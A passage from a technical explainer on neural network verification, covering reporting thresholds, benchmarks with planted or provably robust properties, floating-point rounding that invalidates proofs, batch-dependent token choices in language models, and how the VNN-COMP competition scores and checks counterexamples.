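Excluding a ball also weakens the result, because the verifier proves nothing about states inside it. The system could come close to the equilibrium without ever settling there. Several recent methods cover the ball with a separate mathematical argument. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) derives a ball in which V is guaranteed to decrease and uses the verifier only outside it. *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks* (2026) uses a hand-derived bound for the inner neighbourhood and dReal or α,β-CROWN for the outer shell.

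Violations near the equilibrium can also be real. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) trains networks whose value at the equilibrium isn't guaranteed to be exactly zero, which makes exact counterexamples nearby unavoidable. A smaller δ would not remove them. Instead of a ball or a rectangle, the method excludes from verification the set of states where V is below a chosen level. Since V decreases just outside that set, a system that enters it can't leave, so the certificate still limits the system's behavior in the region the verifier could not check.

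## How does the threshold trade false alarms against missed failures?

A tool that reports an input x whenever F(x) ≤ t can raise false alarms if t is positive and miss failures if t is negative. Suppose first that the tool always finds the minimum margin m*. It then reports a failure when m* ≤ t, but the property fails when m* ≤ 0, so the tool can be wrong only when m* lies between 0 and t.

| Threshold | Properties the tool gets wrong | Error |
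|---|---|---|
| t > 0 | those with 0 < m* ≤ t | false alarm |
| t = 0 | none | none |
| t < 0 | those with t < m* ≤ 0 | missed failure |

A positive threshold t cannot cause a missed failure, because any input whose margin F(x) is 0 or less is also below t. A sound verifier, such as a δ-complete one, still returns "verified" only when it has proved F(x) > 0, so a positive t can only add false alarms.

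A negative threshold never adds a false alarm, but it discards shallow failures. The verifier's output then depends on which property it tries to prove. In the earlier example of t = −0.3 on [−1, 1.4], a verifier that tries to prove F(x) > 0 cannot do so and returns "unknown". If it instead proves the weaker property F(x) > −0.3 and prints "verified", that verdict is wrong for the original property. Some users want the weaker property, such as those who set a confidence threshold to ignore low-confidence misclassifications.

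### Testers that only search

Many testers run an attack instead of attempting a proof. The attack searches for inputs that the network misclassifies, and the testers look at the lowest margin it reaches. An actual input has this margin, so it can't be below m*. It equals m* + s, where s ≥ 0 is the search gap. In the earlier example, where gradient descent gets stuck at x = 0 on [−1, 1.3], s is 0.9.

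The tester reports a failure when m* + s ≤ t, or equivalently m* ≤ t − s, so a search gap of s has the same effect as lowering the threshold by s. At t = 0 the tester raises no false alarms, since every input it reports is a real counterexample, but it misses every failure with m* above −s.

Suppose the gap s never exceeds some number S, and the threshold t is set to S. The tester then catches every failure, because m* is at most 0 when the property fails, so the attack returns at most S. False alarms occur only for properties that hold by S or less, since a false alarm means that m* is above 0 and m* + s is at most S.

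Suppose five properties have minimum margins of −0.30, −0.02, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.40, so the first two fail. If the attack overestimates each minimum by 0.04, it returns −0.26, 0.02, 0.05, 0.09 and 0.44.

| Threshold t | Properties reported, by m* | Missed failures | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.30 | none | 2 | 0 |
| 0 | −0.30 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.04 | −0.30, −0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | −0.30, −0.02, 0.01 | 0 | 1 |
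| 0.10 | −0.30, −0.02, 0.01, 0.05 | 0 | 2 |

At t = −0.30 the tester misses even the property whose minimum is exactly −0.30, because the lowest value the attack found was −0.26. At t = 0.04 it makes no errors, but only because the attack stops the same distance, 0.04, above the true minimum for all five properties. If the attack had found the true minimum of the third property but still stopped 0.04 above that of the second, it would have returned 0.01 for the third, which holds, and 0.02 for the second, which fails. Any threshold high enough to catch the failure would then also raise a false alarm.

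A better attack can also cause more false alarms if the threshold stays the same. If the attack improves until s is zero and t stays at 0.04, the property with m* = 0.01 becomes a false alarm, so t has to decrease as the attack gets stronger.

### Choosing t

Suppose a missed failure is c times as bad as a false alarm. Raising t slightly changes the verdict only for properties whose attack result lies between the old threshold and the new one. If 20 properties have results between 0.04 and 0.05, and one of them fails, raising t from 0.04 to 0.05 prevents one missed failure and adds 19 false alarms. This is worthwhile if c is more than 19. More generally, reporting a property is worthwhile when its probability of failing is above 1/(1 + c).

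How serious each error is depends on the application. A false alarm may mean only another hour of verifier time, while a missed failure may put a faulty controller into an aircraft. The choice of t matters more when more properties have results near zero. If two of the 1,000 results lay between 0.04 and 0.05, moving t across that range would change two verdicts.

Setting t = S would avoid this calculation, but S is usually unknown because the gap is the difference between the attack's result and m*, which the tester could not compute. Running the attack again from more starting points may lower the result. If it does, the earlier gap was at least as large as the drop, but this puts no upper limit on the gap that remains.

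A bound on the margin's slope gives an upper limit, S, on how far the attack's result can be above m*. The small network's margin changes by at most 3 per unit of x, so if a tester tries points 0.1 apart, every input is within 0.05 of a tested one and S = 0.15. But for an image with 100 pixels, trying ten values per pixel would take 10¹⁰⁰ tests. A known S would also prove the property whenever the attack's result is above S, because m* must then be positive. A tester with a known S is therefore already a verifier, so there's no reason to expect finding a useful S to be easier than verification.

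### Verdicts from two bounds

A tool can bound the minimum margin m* from both sides instead of guessing the search gap. The attack's result is an upper bound U, and a proof method such as interval arithmetic supplies a lower bound L. If L > 0, the property holds. If U ≤ 0, it fails, and the attack's input is an exact counterexample. If L ≤ 0 < U, the tool returns "unknown". This method needs no threshold, and its definite verdicts are correct as long as both bounds are. The search gap for that property is at most U − L.

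On [−1, 1.3], an attack that finds x = 1.3 gives U = 0.1. The coarser of the two interval calculations shown earlier gives L = −3.5 and the verdict "unknown". The other, which cancels h₂, gives L = 0.1 and proves the property.

For the five invented properties, suppose the proof method always ends up 0.03 below the true minimum.

| m* | Proven lower bound L | Attack's result U | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
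| −0.30 | −0.33 | −0.26 | violated |
| −0.02 | −0.05 | 0.02 | unknown |
| 0.01 | −0.02 | 0.05 | unknown |
| 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.09 | verified |
| 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.44 | verified |

The two unknown cases lie on either side of zero, and a better attack or a tighter proof could settle them. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the verifier NNV starts with the attack, simulating a fixed number of inputs to look for a counterexample. It then tries increasingly precise approximations, and uses an exact analysis where it can. If time runs out, a threshold on U still helps an engineer decide which unknown cases to look at first.

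With two bounds, the tool can also report a near-violation without raising a false alarm. The fourth property has L = 0.02 and U = 0.09, so with δ = 0.1 the tool can report that the property holds and produce an input on which it holds by less than δ. With a single threshold at t = 0.1, the tool would have reported this property as a failure.

### Failures that attacks miss

Missed failures are hard to count in most benchmarks because nobody knows the true answer when every attack fails and no proof succeeds. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) solved this by planting failures. They trained 26 small networks, each with 10 to 75 inputs, to score the wrong class slightly higher than the right one at each planted input, while staying correct on inputs that an attack found elsewhere in the same box.

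Planted counterexamples were kept only if strong attacks missed them. These attacks included gradient descent from 1,000 starting points with 5,000 steps each, and AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks. They missed 206 counterexamples, so a tester that used the same attacks with t = 0 would miss all 206.

The planted failures are shallow because training stopped widening the wrong class's lead once it reached 0.01. If the leads ended near that target, a threshold of −0.02 would discard all of these failures even if a search found them. Their shallowness also helps to hide them. When Zhou and colleagues used a standard loss function that keeps widening the lead, an average of 0 to 1.2 out of ten counterexamples stayed hidden, depending on the setting. With the 0.01 target, the average was 5.8 to 10.

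The failing regions are also tiny. On one network, the nearest correctly classified input was on average 0.00026 from the planted counterexample, in a box with radius 0.5. On another, the average distance was 0.00073, in a box with radius 0.2.

A positive threshold might not help here. The attack would have to come close enough to the tiny failing region for the margin to drop, and the second training goal is meant to keep margins high everywhere else. A threshold high enough to catch the planted failure could then flag most of the properties that hold. The benchmark records whether an attack succeeded but not the lowest margin it reached, so it provides no value for S. It does show that a thousand restarts can still leave a gap that isn't negligible.

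Zhou and colleagues then gave the networks to four verifiers, with 100 seconds per property. Most of the time the verifiers found neither a counterexample nor a proof. On the small vision transformers, for instance, they found none of the planted failures. But three of the four also returned "verified" for properties with a known counterexample:

- α,β-CROWN and another verifier, NeuralSAT, did so on two networks that average neighbouring values together. Both tools used a software library that wrongly assumed the averaging windows always move by their own width. The library's developers have since fixed the error.
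- The 2023 version of a third verifier, Marabou, did so on one network with tanh activations and two transformers. The cause is unknown, and the 2024 version made no false claims on the networks it supports.

These missed failures came from programming errors that made the lower bound L wrong, so neither a different choice of t nor a three-way verdict would have prevented them.

A verifier that passes this benchmark may still contain bugs. Zhou and colleagues deliberately broke α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT by shrinking the input region and the intermediate ranges that their proofs must cover. On four networks, the first false "verified" result appeared only after they shrank these by 26% to 50%. A verifier with a smaller error would usually have timed out before reporting a proof.

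Verifiers have since become much better at finding hidden failures. On a 2026 version of the benchmark with 60 properties, Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN found 45 counterexamples, the competition's runner-up Vibecheck found 39, PyRAT found 7 and CORA found none. The organisers penalised one of α,β-CROWN's answers and eight of NeuralSAT's. The wide range between tools suggests that the search gap measured for one attack does little to predict the gap for another.

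### False alarms on robust networks

The opposite experiment uses properties that certainly hold, so every report of a failure is a false alarm. In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) built 225 such properties and ran five verifiers on each for up to 600 seconds.

One of their constructions uses pairs of ReLUs whose inputs always add up to a fixed positive number. For example, the inputs could be 0.1 + u and 0.1 − u, where u varies with the network's input, so at least one of them is always 0.1 or more. The required class's score is the larger of the two outputs (with several pairs, the smallest of these larger values), and every other class scores zero, so the margin is never below 0.1. But either ReLU can be off, and a proof method that treats them separately allows both to be off at once, which would make the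 margin zero. PyRAT proved all 14 properties of this kind, α,β-CROWN proved 13, NeuralSAT 6 and Marabou 2.

To get a very small margin, Troxell and colleagues compute the exact distance from a reference input to the nearest counterexample, then set the perturbation radius just below it. With the radius at 0.999 times that distance, a number of verifiers reported failures that don't exist. Troxell and colleagues attribute many of these false alarms mainly to numerical tolerances, which can act as a small positive t that the user never chose.

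In the small network, the exact counterexample nearest to x = 1 is at x = 4/3, a distance of 1/3. A box around x = 1 with radius 0.333, or 0.999 times that distance, contains no exact counterexample. Its lowest margin is 0.001, so any t of 0.001 or more produces a false alarm.

Troxell and colleagues also tested radii slightly above the exact distance, where a counterexample does exist. One popular verifier wrongly returned "robust" because of a bug in how it handled output conditions joined by "or". Its developers have fixed the bug. The same construction method exposed both kinds of error, one on each side of the exact distance.

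A small minimum margin is only one of five measures Troxell and colleagues use to describe how difficult a property is. They estimate it by sampling, so the estimate is an upper bound and, as they note, certifies nothing. A second measure is the difference between this estimate and the lower bound from interval arithmetic, divided by the size of the estimate. For the small network on [−1, 1.3], the difference is 3.6 and the estimate is 0.1, so the ratio is 36. On 16 properties from a set of digit-recognition networks, the ratio was at least 200,000. Troxell and colleagues suggest that such loose bounds are the main reason verifiers struggle with these properties. In such cases, an "unknown" result is better evidence about the proof method than about how close the network is to failing.

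The other three measures describe how many units have no fixed state, how much the network's local behaviour varies, and how many inputs the margin is sensitive to. A property can therefore have a large margin and still be very hard to verify.

According to Ladner and colleagues, one benchmark in the annual competition encodes 100 random logical formulas as networks, so that a counterexample exists exactly when some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula. Half of the formulas are known to be satisfiable and the rest unsatisfiable. Four tools, including α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, answered all 100 correctly, while SuperSimple solved 65 and received penalties on 14.

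Known answers also let a tester sweep the threshold on real networks. At each value of t, the tester could count missed failures among planted failures and false alarms among provably robust properties. This would produce a table like the one for the five invented properties, but with measured search gaps instead of an assumed 0.04. The results would still depend on how closely the constructed networks resemble the ones a user wants to check.

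### Requirements about averages

A search gap can only make a network look safer than it is. When a requirement concerns an average, the tester estimates it from a sample, and the estimate can be too high or too low. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) analyses this case as part of a theory of whether an AI system that meets the requirements used in its training also meets others. Each requirement limits the average of a loss between 0 and 1 over a distribution of examples. For example, a requirement for a self-driving car could limit how often it collides in hazardous situations.

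The test draws n requirements at random and k fresh examples for each. It accepts the system only if the sample average is within the limit for every requirement drawn. It is meant to detect requirements whose true average exceeds the limit by more than a chosen amount γ.

Such a requirement passes only if the sample average comes out more than γ too low. By a standard inequality (Hoeffding's), the probability of this is at most exp(−2kγ²). With k = ln 2 / (2γ²), rounded up, it is at most one half, so the test catches each such requirement at least half the time. If more than a share p of all requirements are this bad, each draw exposes one with probability at least p/2. The probability that all n draws pass is then at most exp(−np/2). Choosing n = 2 ln(1/q) / p, rounded up, brings this down to q. (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua write ε for p and δ for q.)

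For γ = 0.1, p = 0.05 and q = 0.05, the test needs 35 examples for each of 120 requirements, or 4,200 in total. Reducing γ to 0.01 raises these numbers to 3,466 and 415,920. The number of examples grows with 1/γ², so detecting violations one tenth the size takes about a hundred times as many.

A system that passes could still exceed every limit by γ or less, because the theorem counts only larger violations. Up to a share p of the requirements, including those most dangerous to violate, could also fail by any amount. Each requirement concerns an average, so a rare input with a terrible outcome may barely affect it, even though that one input would be enough for an exact counterexample.

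The theorem limits how often the test accepts a bad system but not how often it rejects a good one. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua point out that a requirement met exactly at its limit can fail through sampling noise. The same can happen when a system makes fewer errors than the limit allows. Suppose every requirement allows errors on half of its examples, and the system errs on 40%. With 35 examples, each requirement has about an 11% chance of failing the test. Since all 120 requirements must pass, the test would almost always reject this system. By the same inequality, about 390 examples per requirement would reduce the chance of rejecting the system to below 5%.

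A tester who cannot tolerate even small violations can tighten every limit by γ before running the test. A requirement that fails by any amount then passes only if its sample average is more than γ too low, so the same calculation covers every violation. However, as with setting t = S in a search, this causes false alarms, because requirements that the system meets by less than γ will tend to fail the test. A smaller γ puts fewer requirements in this range, but the number of examples needed to test each requirement grows with 1/γ².

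## Does an exact counterexample survive on real hardware?

Most verifiers treat a network as a function on real numbers, computed exactly. A deployed network uses floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant binary digits, so the machine rounds after almost every operation. An input that violates a property in exact arithmetic may therefore satisfy it on the machine, or the reverse.

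Single precision, the usual format for networks, keeps 24 significant bits, and double precision keeps 53. In single precision, computing 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ from left to right gives 0. The exact result of the first step is 16,777,217, which needs 25 bits, so single precision rounds it to 16,777,216. Double precision has room for the extra bit and gives 1. Single precision also gives 1 if the machine does the subtraction first, as 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1.

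The order matters because a neuron may add up thousands of products, and processors split the sum into parts. How they split it depends on the chip, the software library and the number of inputs processed at once.

Suppose the required class scores 0.5 and its only rival scores 2²⁴ + x − 2²⁴. At x = 1 the exact margin is −0.5, so x = 1 is an exact counterexample. On a machine that computes in single precision from left to right, the rival scores 0 and the margin is 0.5, so the counterexample disappears. If the two classes swap scores, the same machine produces a failure that does not exist in exact arithmetic.

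The small network from the earlier sections has the same problem with numbers of ordinary size. Its only exact counterexample on [−1, 4/3] is x = 4/3, and no binary floating-point number equals 4/3. The largest single-precision number below 4/3 is about 1.33333325, where the exact margin is 2⁻²², or about 0.00000024. At that input the score of class 1 needs 25 bits, but single precision holds only 24. Rounding lowers the score by exactly 2⁻²², so the two classes tie. If ties count as failures, this input violates the property in single precision but not in double precision.

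### The borderline band

Let F(x) be the exact margin and F̂(x) the margin that a particular machine computes. Suppose that rounding never moves the margin by more than η, for any allowed input and any machine under consideration:

|F̂(x) − F(x)| ≤ η

If F(x) > η, then F̂(x) ≥ F(x) − η > 0, and every such machine chooses the required class. If F(x) < −η, then F̂(x) ≤ F(x) + η < 0, and every such machine chooses a different class. For margins from −η to η, the bound doesn't determine the sign of F̂(x), and the outcome can depend on the machine.

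A verifier that proves m* > η has therefore proved the property for all these machines. Setting the reporting threshold t to η catches every input that could fail on some machine, while setting it just below −η limits the reports to inputs that fail on all of them. Near-violations with margins up to η deserve attention because any of them could be a real failure once the network is running.

For the small network on [−1, 1.4], rounding can change the margin in only four additions, because each score takes two additions after the hidden units and any rounding in h₂ affects both scores equally. The results of these additions stay below 8, where single precision rounds by at most 2⁻²², so η = 4 × 2⁻²² = 2⁻²⁰, or about 0.00000095, whatever order the machine adds in. Since the margin falls by 3 per unit of x, the band covers only inputs within about 0.0000003 of 4/3. The near-violation at x =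 1.3 has a margin about 100,000 times η, so no single-precision machine would get it wrong.

### Proofs that fail on the machine

In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) built small networks with very large weights and tested MIPVerify, a complete verifier, on them. They tried 8,500 combinations of settings with each of three underlying solvers. Every network had a counterexample, but MIPVerify always reported that there was none, because its solvers rounded away a 1, much as in the sum above. Zombori and colleagues argue that verifiers should check the network as machines compute it, with the operations in any order.

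In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) used unmodified, ordinarily trained networks, unlike those above, which were designed to deceive. They darkened an image until MIPVerify could only just prove the network robust around it, so the region contained an input with a margin barely above zero. They then made tiny random changes to that input, staying inside the region, until the network misclassified it when run.

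Jia and Rinard did this for 32 images from each of two datasets, on five implementations of the same calculations, and succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. They succeeded most often on Winograd convolution, a faster method with larger rounding errors, in 32 of 64 cases. On plain matrix multiplication, run on the same graphics processor, they succeeded in 8 of 64. Because they had moved every image to the edge of what the verifier could prove, these figures don't estimate how often they would succeed with ordinary images.

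CROWN, an incomplete verifier, proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original images of handwritten digits but for none of the darkened ones. Its bounds are loose, so it can prove a property only when the property holds with some margin. A sufficiently conservative verifier might therefore be safe from rounding errors even if it doesn't account for them.

In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) tested this on a certifier that approves an input if its margin is above L·ε, where L is an upper bound on the margin's slope. L is usually far too high, which provides slack. The certifier also does its own arithmetic in exact fractions, and its developers had formally verified it.

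Its guarantees still failed on running networks. For each of three image classifiers, Murray collected 30 certified inputs that each had a differently classified input within the certified radius. These radii were only about 0.00000004 to 0.000002. A search around ordinary test images found no counterexamples at the radii people normally use, such as 0.3 for handwritten digits.

Murray then changed the weights to add a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and cancel it in the output layer. This barely affects the exact scores but makes rounding errors about a million times larger. The digit classifier's accuracy went from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at radius 0.3. For 24 of those, the search now found a misclassified image within the radius. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, a similar change that added four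 million led to 370 false certificates. The slack had protected the original networks only because their rounding errors happened to be small, and the certifier never checks this.

### Theoretical and practical soundness

These failures show that a verifier can be "sound" in two senses. It is theoretically sound if its proofs hold for the exact network, despite any rounding in the verifier's calculations. It is practically sound if its proofs hold for the numbers the deployed machine computes.

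Interval arithmetic can provide theoretical soundness if the verifier always rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up, as PyRAT does. But if such a verifier computes 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 from left to right, it gets the interval [1, 1], which is correct for the exact value. A single-precision machine that adds the 1 before subtracting gets 0, which is outside that interval. If the verifier had used the machine's order and precision, it would have got [0, 2], which contains both results. Careful rounding therefore does not guarantee practical soundness, and even a proof that accounts for one machine's order of operations may not apply to another machine.

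An attacker can exploit this gap. Murray describes backdoors triggered by the computing environment rather than by a special input, so that the network misbehaves when the order of addition or the precision changes. Murray also reports that many current verifiers, including α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Marabou, assume real arithmetic both for the network and for their own calculations. Their "verified" verdicts are then reliable for the exact network only if the verifier's rounding is harmless, and for the deployed network only if the network's own rounding is harmless too.

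### Why a useful η is hard to obtain

For a large network, a guaranteed η has to allow for the worst rounding in every layer, on every input in the region. This is difficult partly because the sums are long. When a neuron adds n products, the rounding error can reach roughly n·u times the total size of those products, where u is the largest relative error of one operation. This bound holds for any order of addition. In single precision u is 2⁻²⁴, so for the 3,072 input values of a CIFAR-10 image n·u is about 0.00018. In half precision, a 16-bit format, u is 2⁻¹¹ and n·u is 1.5. The bound is then useless because it exceeds the total size of the products.

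Errors also grow on their way through the network. Murray bounds the error after layer ℓ by

D_ℓ = α_ℓ · D_ℓ₋₁ + β_ℓ

where α_ℓ is essentially the most that the layer can stretch an error it receives and β_ℓ is the new rounding error it adds. As an invented example, if every layer can double an error and adds one unit of its own, the bound after ten layers is 1,023 units. Real errors rarely point in the worst direction at every layer, so the actual error is usually far smaller than the bound.

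Murray's new certifier subtracts this bound from the margin twice. The first subtraction turns the margin computed at the test input into a lower limit on the exact margin there. The certifier then subtracts L·ε to cover nearby inputs, and subtracts the rounding bound again because the machine will round on those inputs too. If the result is positive, the guarantee holds for the network as it runs on the machine.

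On five of six models, this reduced the share of certified test inputs by 0.2 to 6.1 percentage points. On the sixth, a CIFAR-10 model, the share fell from 46.1% to 18.9%, because the allowance for rounding was on average slightly larger than the allowance for changing the input. Another classifier with the same architecture lost only 1.2 points, so network size was not the cause. Murray attributes the loss to the CIFAR-10 inputs, whose values are very large compared with the certified radius and therefore produce larger rounding errors.

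Measured rounding errors can replace part of the worst-case analysis. Murray also ran each network in double precision, where rounding errors are tiny, and compared the results with single precision. With these measurements, the certifier approved 33.0% of the CIFAR-10 images. In half precision, it approved no images for any model.

The way a verifier accounts for rounding can matter even more. To allow for floating-point rounding, ERAN, an earlier verifier, adds an error term to each product in its analysis, and these terms build up from layer to layer. On one handwriting dataset, 54.5% of test images were both correctly classified and verified when Murray ignored the network's rounding, but only 0.7% were when Murray accounted for rounding in single precision. Even 0.7% was too high, because Murray's set-up counted only part of the rounding.

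Jia and Rinard warn that guessing η instead of proving it guarantees nothing. If a user verifies a radius of 0.1 and claims only 0.09999, the real error may still be larger than that allowance, and an attacker can rescale the network's scores. Murray's bound covers ordinary sums in any order, but not hardware that merges several operations into one or uses special low-precision units.

Another option is to design the network so that its rounding errors can be corrected. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting all activations to multiples of a number s₀ and all weights to multiples of a number s₁. Every exact sum of products is then a multiple of s₀s₁. If implementation errors stay below s₀s₁/2, rounding each result to the nearest multiple restores the exact value on every machine. When the multiples are widely spaced, even a very loose error bound is enough, provided the network still works with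 such coarse numbers. *Lazy Arithmetic using Systolic Arrays for Closing the Verification Gap* (2026) instead proposes changing the hardware so that small devices compute with real numbers directly.

Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026) proved in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* that verifying linear properties of ReLU networks is still NP-complete when the arithmetic has a fixed finite precision, as it is in exact arithmetic.

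### Verifying the code

The most direct way to handle rounding is to verify the program that will run. ONNX, the usual file format for exchanging networks, does not fix the order of operations. A C program can specify both the order and the number format, and general-purpose software verifiers can then analyze its computation down to the individual bit.

In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) built 912 such test problems, ranging from single activation functions to whole networks. One concerns SoftSign, the activation function x / (1 + |x|), which never decreases in exact arithmetic. In single-precision code it can decrease: it gives 0.9375 at x = 15 but about 0.93749994 at x ≈ 15.00000286, because adding 1 to the second input rounds the denominator up.

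Manino and colleagues ran eight software verifiers on every problem, with 900 seconds of processor time for each attempt. Of all the verdicts, 11% were correct, 3% were incorrect and the rest were inconclusive. Of the 1,018 definite verdicts, 225 (22%) were wrong: 215 false alarms and 10 missed failures. Many of the errors involved standard mathematical functions such as the exponential. When they supplied C code for these functions, two of the tools made far fewer mistakes on the affected problems. Seven of the eight tools solved none of the problems on the networks taken from the annual verification competition, which have 32 to 256 neurons per layer.

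In the same study, Manino and colleagues tested whether counterexamples survive by translating these competition networks and their properties into C and running the counterexamples that competition tools had found. Of 208 properties with a reported failure, 206 still failed in the C version. For the other two, none of the five or six recorded counterexamples worked. Most of the failures were evidently large enough to survive rounding, at least in this one implementation and on fairly small networks.

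Checking a counterexample this way takes one run of the network, in the format and with the library that the user will deploy. No check for a proof takes so little computation, so Manino and colleagues had to trust the competition tools' reports that a property held.

### Near-tied tokens in language models

Rounding can change a result even when the model, the input and the hardware stay the same. A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, giving every possible token a score. In greedy decoding it picks the token with the highest score, so without rounding, the same prompt would always produce the same text. Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size affects how the graphics processor splits up its sums. This changes the rounding and shifts the scores slightly, so if the top two are nearly tied, the model can pick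 a different token.

In *MarginGate*, Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026) measured how often changing the batch changed the chosen token in five models that compute in BF16, a 16-bit format with only eight significant bits. The token changed in 0.3% to 1.3% of steps. They stopped counting at each response's first difference, because after that the model is continuing a different text.

MarginGate is their method for correcting these changes without recomputing every step. At each step, it computes the margin between the highest and second-highest scores. If the margin is below a threshold τ, MarginGate repeats the step with a calculation that always adds in the same order. If the result is a different token, MarginGate uses that token and replaces the data the model stored for the step.

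If the batch changes each score by at most e, the gap between two scores changes by at most 2e, so only margins up to 2e are at risk. Chu and colleagues measured the largest score change on a set of sample prompts, used twice that value to guide which values of the threshold τ to try, and picked the smallest one at which every response matched the reference.

| Model | Threshold τ | Steps rechecked | Responses matching the reference | Added time |
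|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.5 | 4.14% | 97.5% | 6.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 11.75% | 98.3% | 18.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 18.56% | 100% | 29.0% |
| DSR1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 8 | 37.08% | 97.5% | 51.8% |
| DSR1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 16 | 49.50% | 100% | 84.5% |

For Llama-3.1-8B, checking every token would have added 64.6% to the running time, so the threshold saved more than half of the extra time. The saving shrinks as batches grow, and with 32 requests in a batch instead of 8, MarginGate added 61.6% and checking every token 73.8%. For DSR1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model trained to reason at length, checking every token would have added 72.0%, less than MarginGate did. Near-ties are so common in that model that half of all steps triggered a recheck. Chu and colleagues' prototype also has to go back and restart the response after each correction, which closer integration with the server could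 avoid.

Most rechecks change nothing. Llama-3.1-8B changed tokens in 0.48% of steps on the same set of mathematics problems, so MarginGate rechecked roughly 39 steps for each token at risk. A recheck that corrects nothing takes some time but does not affect the answer. Chu and colleagues chose high thresholds because a missed change can alter the rest of the response.

The results also show that an estimate of η from a sample can be too low. For Llama-3.1-8B the measured band was 1.81, yet a threshold of 2 still missed some changes. For DSR1-Distill-Qwen-7B the band was 7.75, and a threshold of 8 also missed some. The largest error in a sample of prompts is only a lower bound on the largest possible error, so the 100% in the table applies only to the responses tested.

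Even a perfect match would only make the output reproducible. The second calculation also rounds, so when two scores are nearly tied, it may consistently pick a different token from the one exact arithmetic would choose.

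## How does the verification competition judge borderline counterexamples?

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) runs verifiers on the same problems and scores every answer. Its organisers therefore have to decide whether an input counts as a counterexample when one machine computes a slightly negative margin for it and another computes a slightly positive one. They tried two approaches side by side in 2025 and adopted a third in 2026.

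According to the VNN-COMP website, the competition grew out of a 2019 workshop and began in 2020. Each problem, called an instance, consists of a network, a property and a time limit. Related instances form a benchmark. The ACAS Xu benchmark, for example, has 186 instances with a limit of 116 seconds each. Teams submit their tools with scripts that install and run them, and the organisers run every tool on rented cloud machines of similar cost. The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 3,618 instances in 30 benchmarks.

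### Scoring

A correct "verified" or "violated" earns 10 points and an incorrect one costs 150. A tool that answers "unknown", crashes or runs out of time gets nothing. If an answer has probability p of being correct, giving it is better than answering "unknown" when

10p − 150(1 − p) > 0

which means p > 150/160, or 93.75%. The penalty used to be smaller. Müller, Brix and colleagues (2022), in *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)*, put it at 100 points, which made answering worthwhile above about 91%, ignoring a small bonus for speed.

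Two results from 2026 fall on either side of the 93.75% line. On a benchmark of 1,080 sentence-classification instances, the tool nnenum gave 841 correct answers and 54 incorrect ones, so 94.0% of its answers were correct, and it scored 310 points. NeuralSAT gave more correct answers, 963, but also 86 incorrect ones, so 91.8% of its answers were correct, and it scored −3,270.

The organisers then rescale each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100, and they add up the results. In the 2026 tables, a negative total on a benchmark becomes a score of 0. Once a tool's total is below zero, further errors on that benchmark don't lower its score, so the 93.75% rule applies only to tools whose total is still positive.

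### Who has to supply the evidence

For most instances, nobody knows the true answer in advance. When tools disagree, the tool that reports a violation must supply the violating input, and the organisers run the network on it to check. A "verified" answer needs no evidence and stands unless another tool produces a valid counterexample.

The 93.75% is therefore the probability that the organisers will accept the answer, which can differ from the probability that it is true. SobolBox, a tool that only samples and searches, returns "verified" when the outputs it has computed rule out a violation. Its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound", but they earn the same 10 points as a proof if no competitor finds a counterexample.

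On a vision-transformer benchmark in the 2026 competition, the tool ACT answered "verified" on all 200 instances, while α,β-CROWN, the overall winner, did so on 123. No tool produced a counterexample, so ACT got full points for all 200, and α,β-CROWN scored 61.5 on the benchmark. The benchmark's designers had removed most images that a strong attack could break, and they warn that it may not expose unsound verifiers. ACT's answers may all be correct, but the scoring could not confirm this.

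Some benchmarks include instances meant to catch false proofs. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) describes an image benchmark in which about 18% of the instances have known adversarial examples and were kept for this purpose.

### Tolerances before 2025

The competition's 2022 and 2024 rules require a "valid" counterexample but give no numerical tolerance. Ladner and colleagues write that earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that missed the specification's constraints by no more than a fixed tolerance, but they don't say how large it was.

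Brix and colleagues had to settle a related question in 2024. Tools were supposed to submit both an input and the network's output on it, but some left out the output and others gave one that differed from what the organisers computed. The rules did not cover these cases, so the organisers discarded all the submitted outputs and recomputed them with ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks. From then on, a counterexample's validity depended on the organisers' calculation, not the tool's.

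The published counts of incorrect results also include errors unrelated to margins. In 2024 NeuralSAT had 281 incorrect results and CORA had 101. Brix and colleagues later noted that they had penalised both tools for correct results in the wrong format. NeuralSAT came last in the main ranking that year with a score of 0. In 2026 the new tool Agate had 955 incorrect results, and its developer reports that a last-minute bug corrupted its counterexamples.

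### Two sets of results in 2025

While preparing the 2025 results, the organisers found counterexamples that worked while the tool was running but failed, because of rounding, when replayed on different hardware. Kaulen and colleagues had not come across this in earlier competitions. They scored the tools twice, once requiring an exact violation and once allowing a tolerance of 10⁻⁶.

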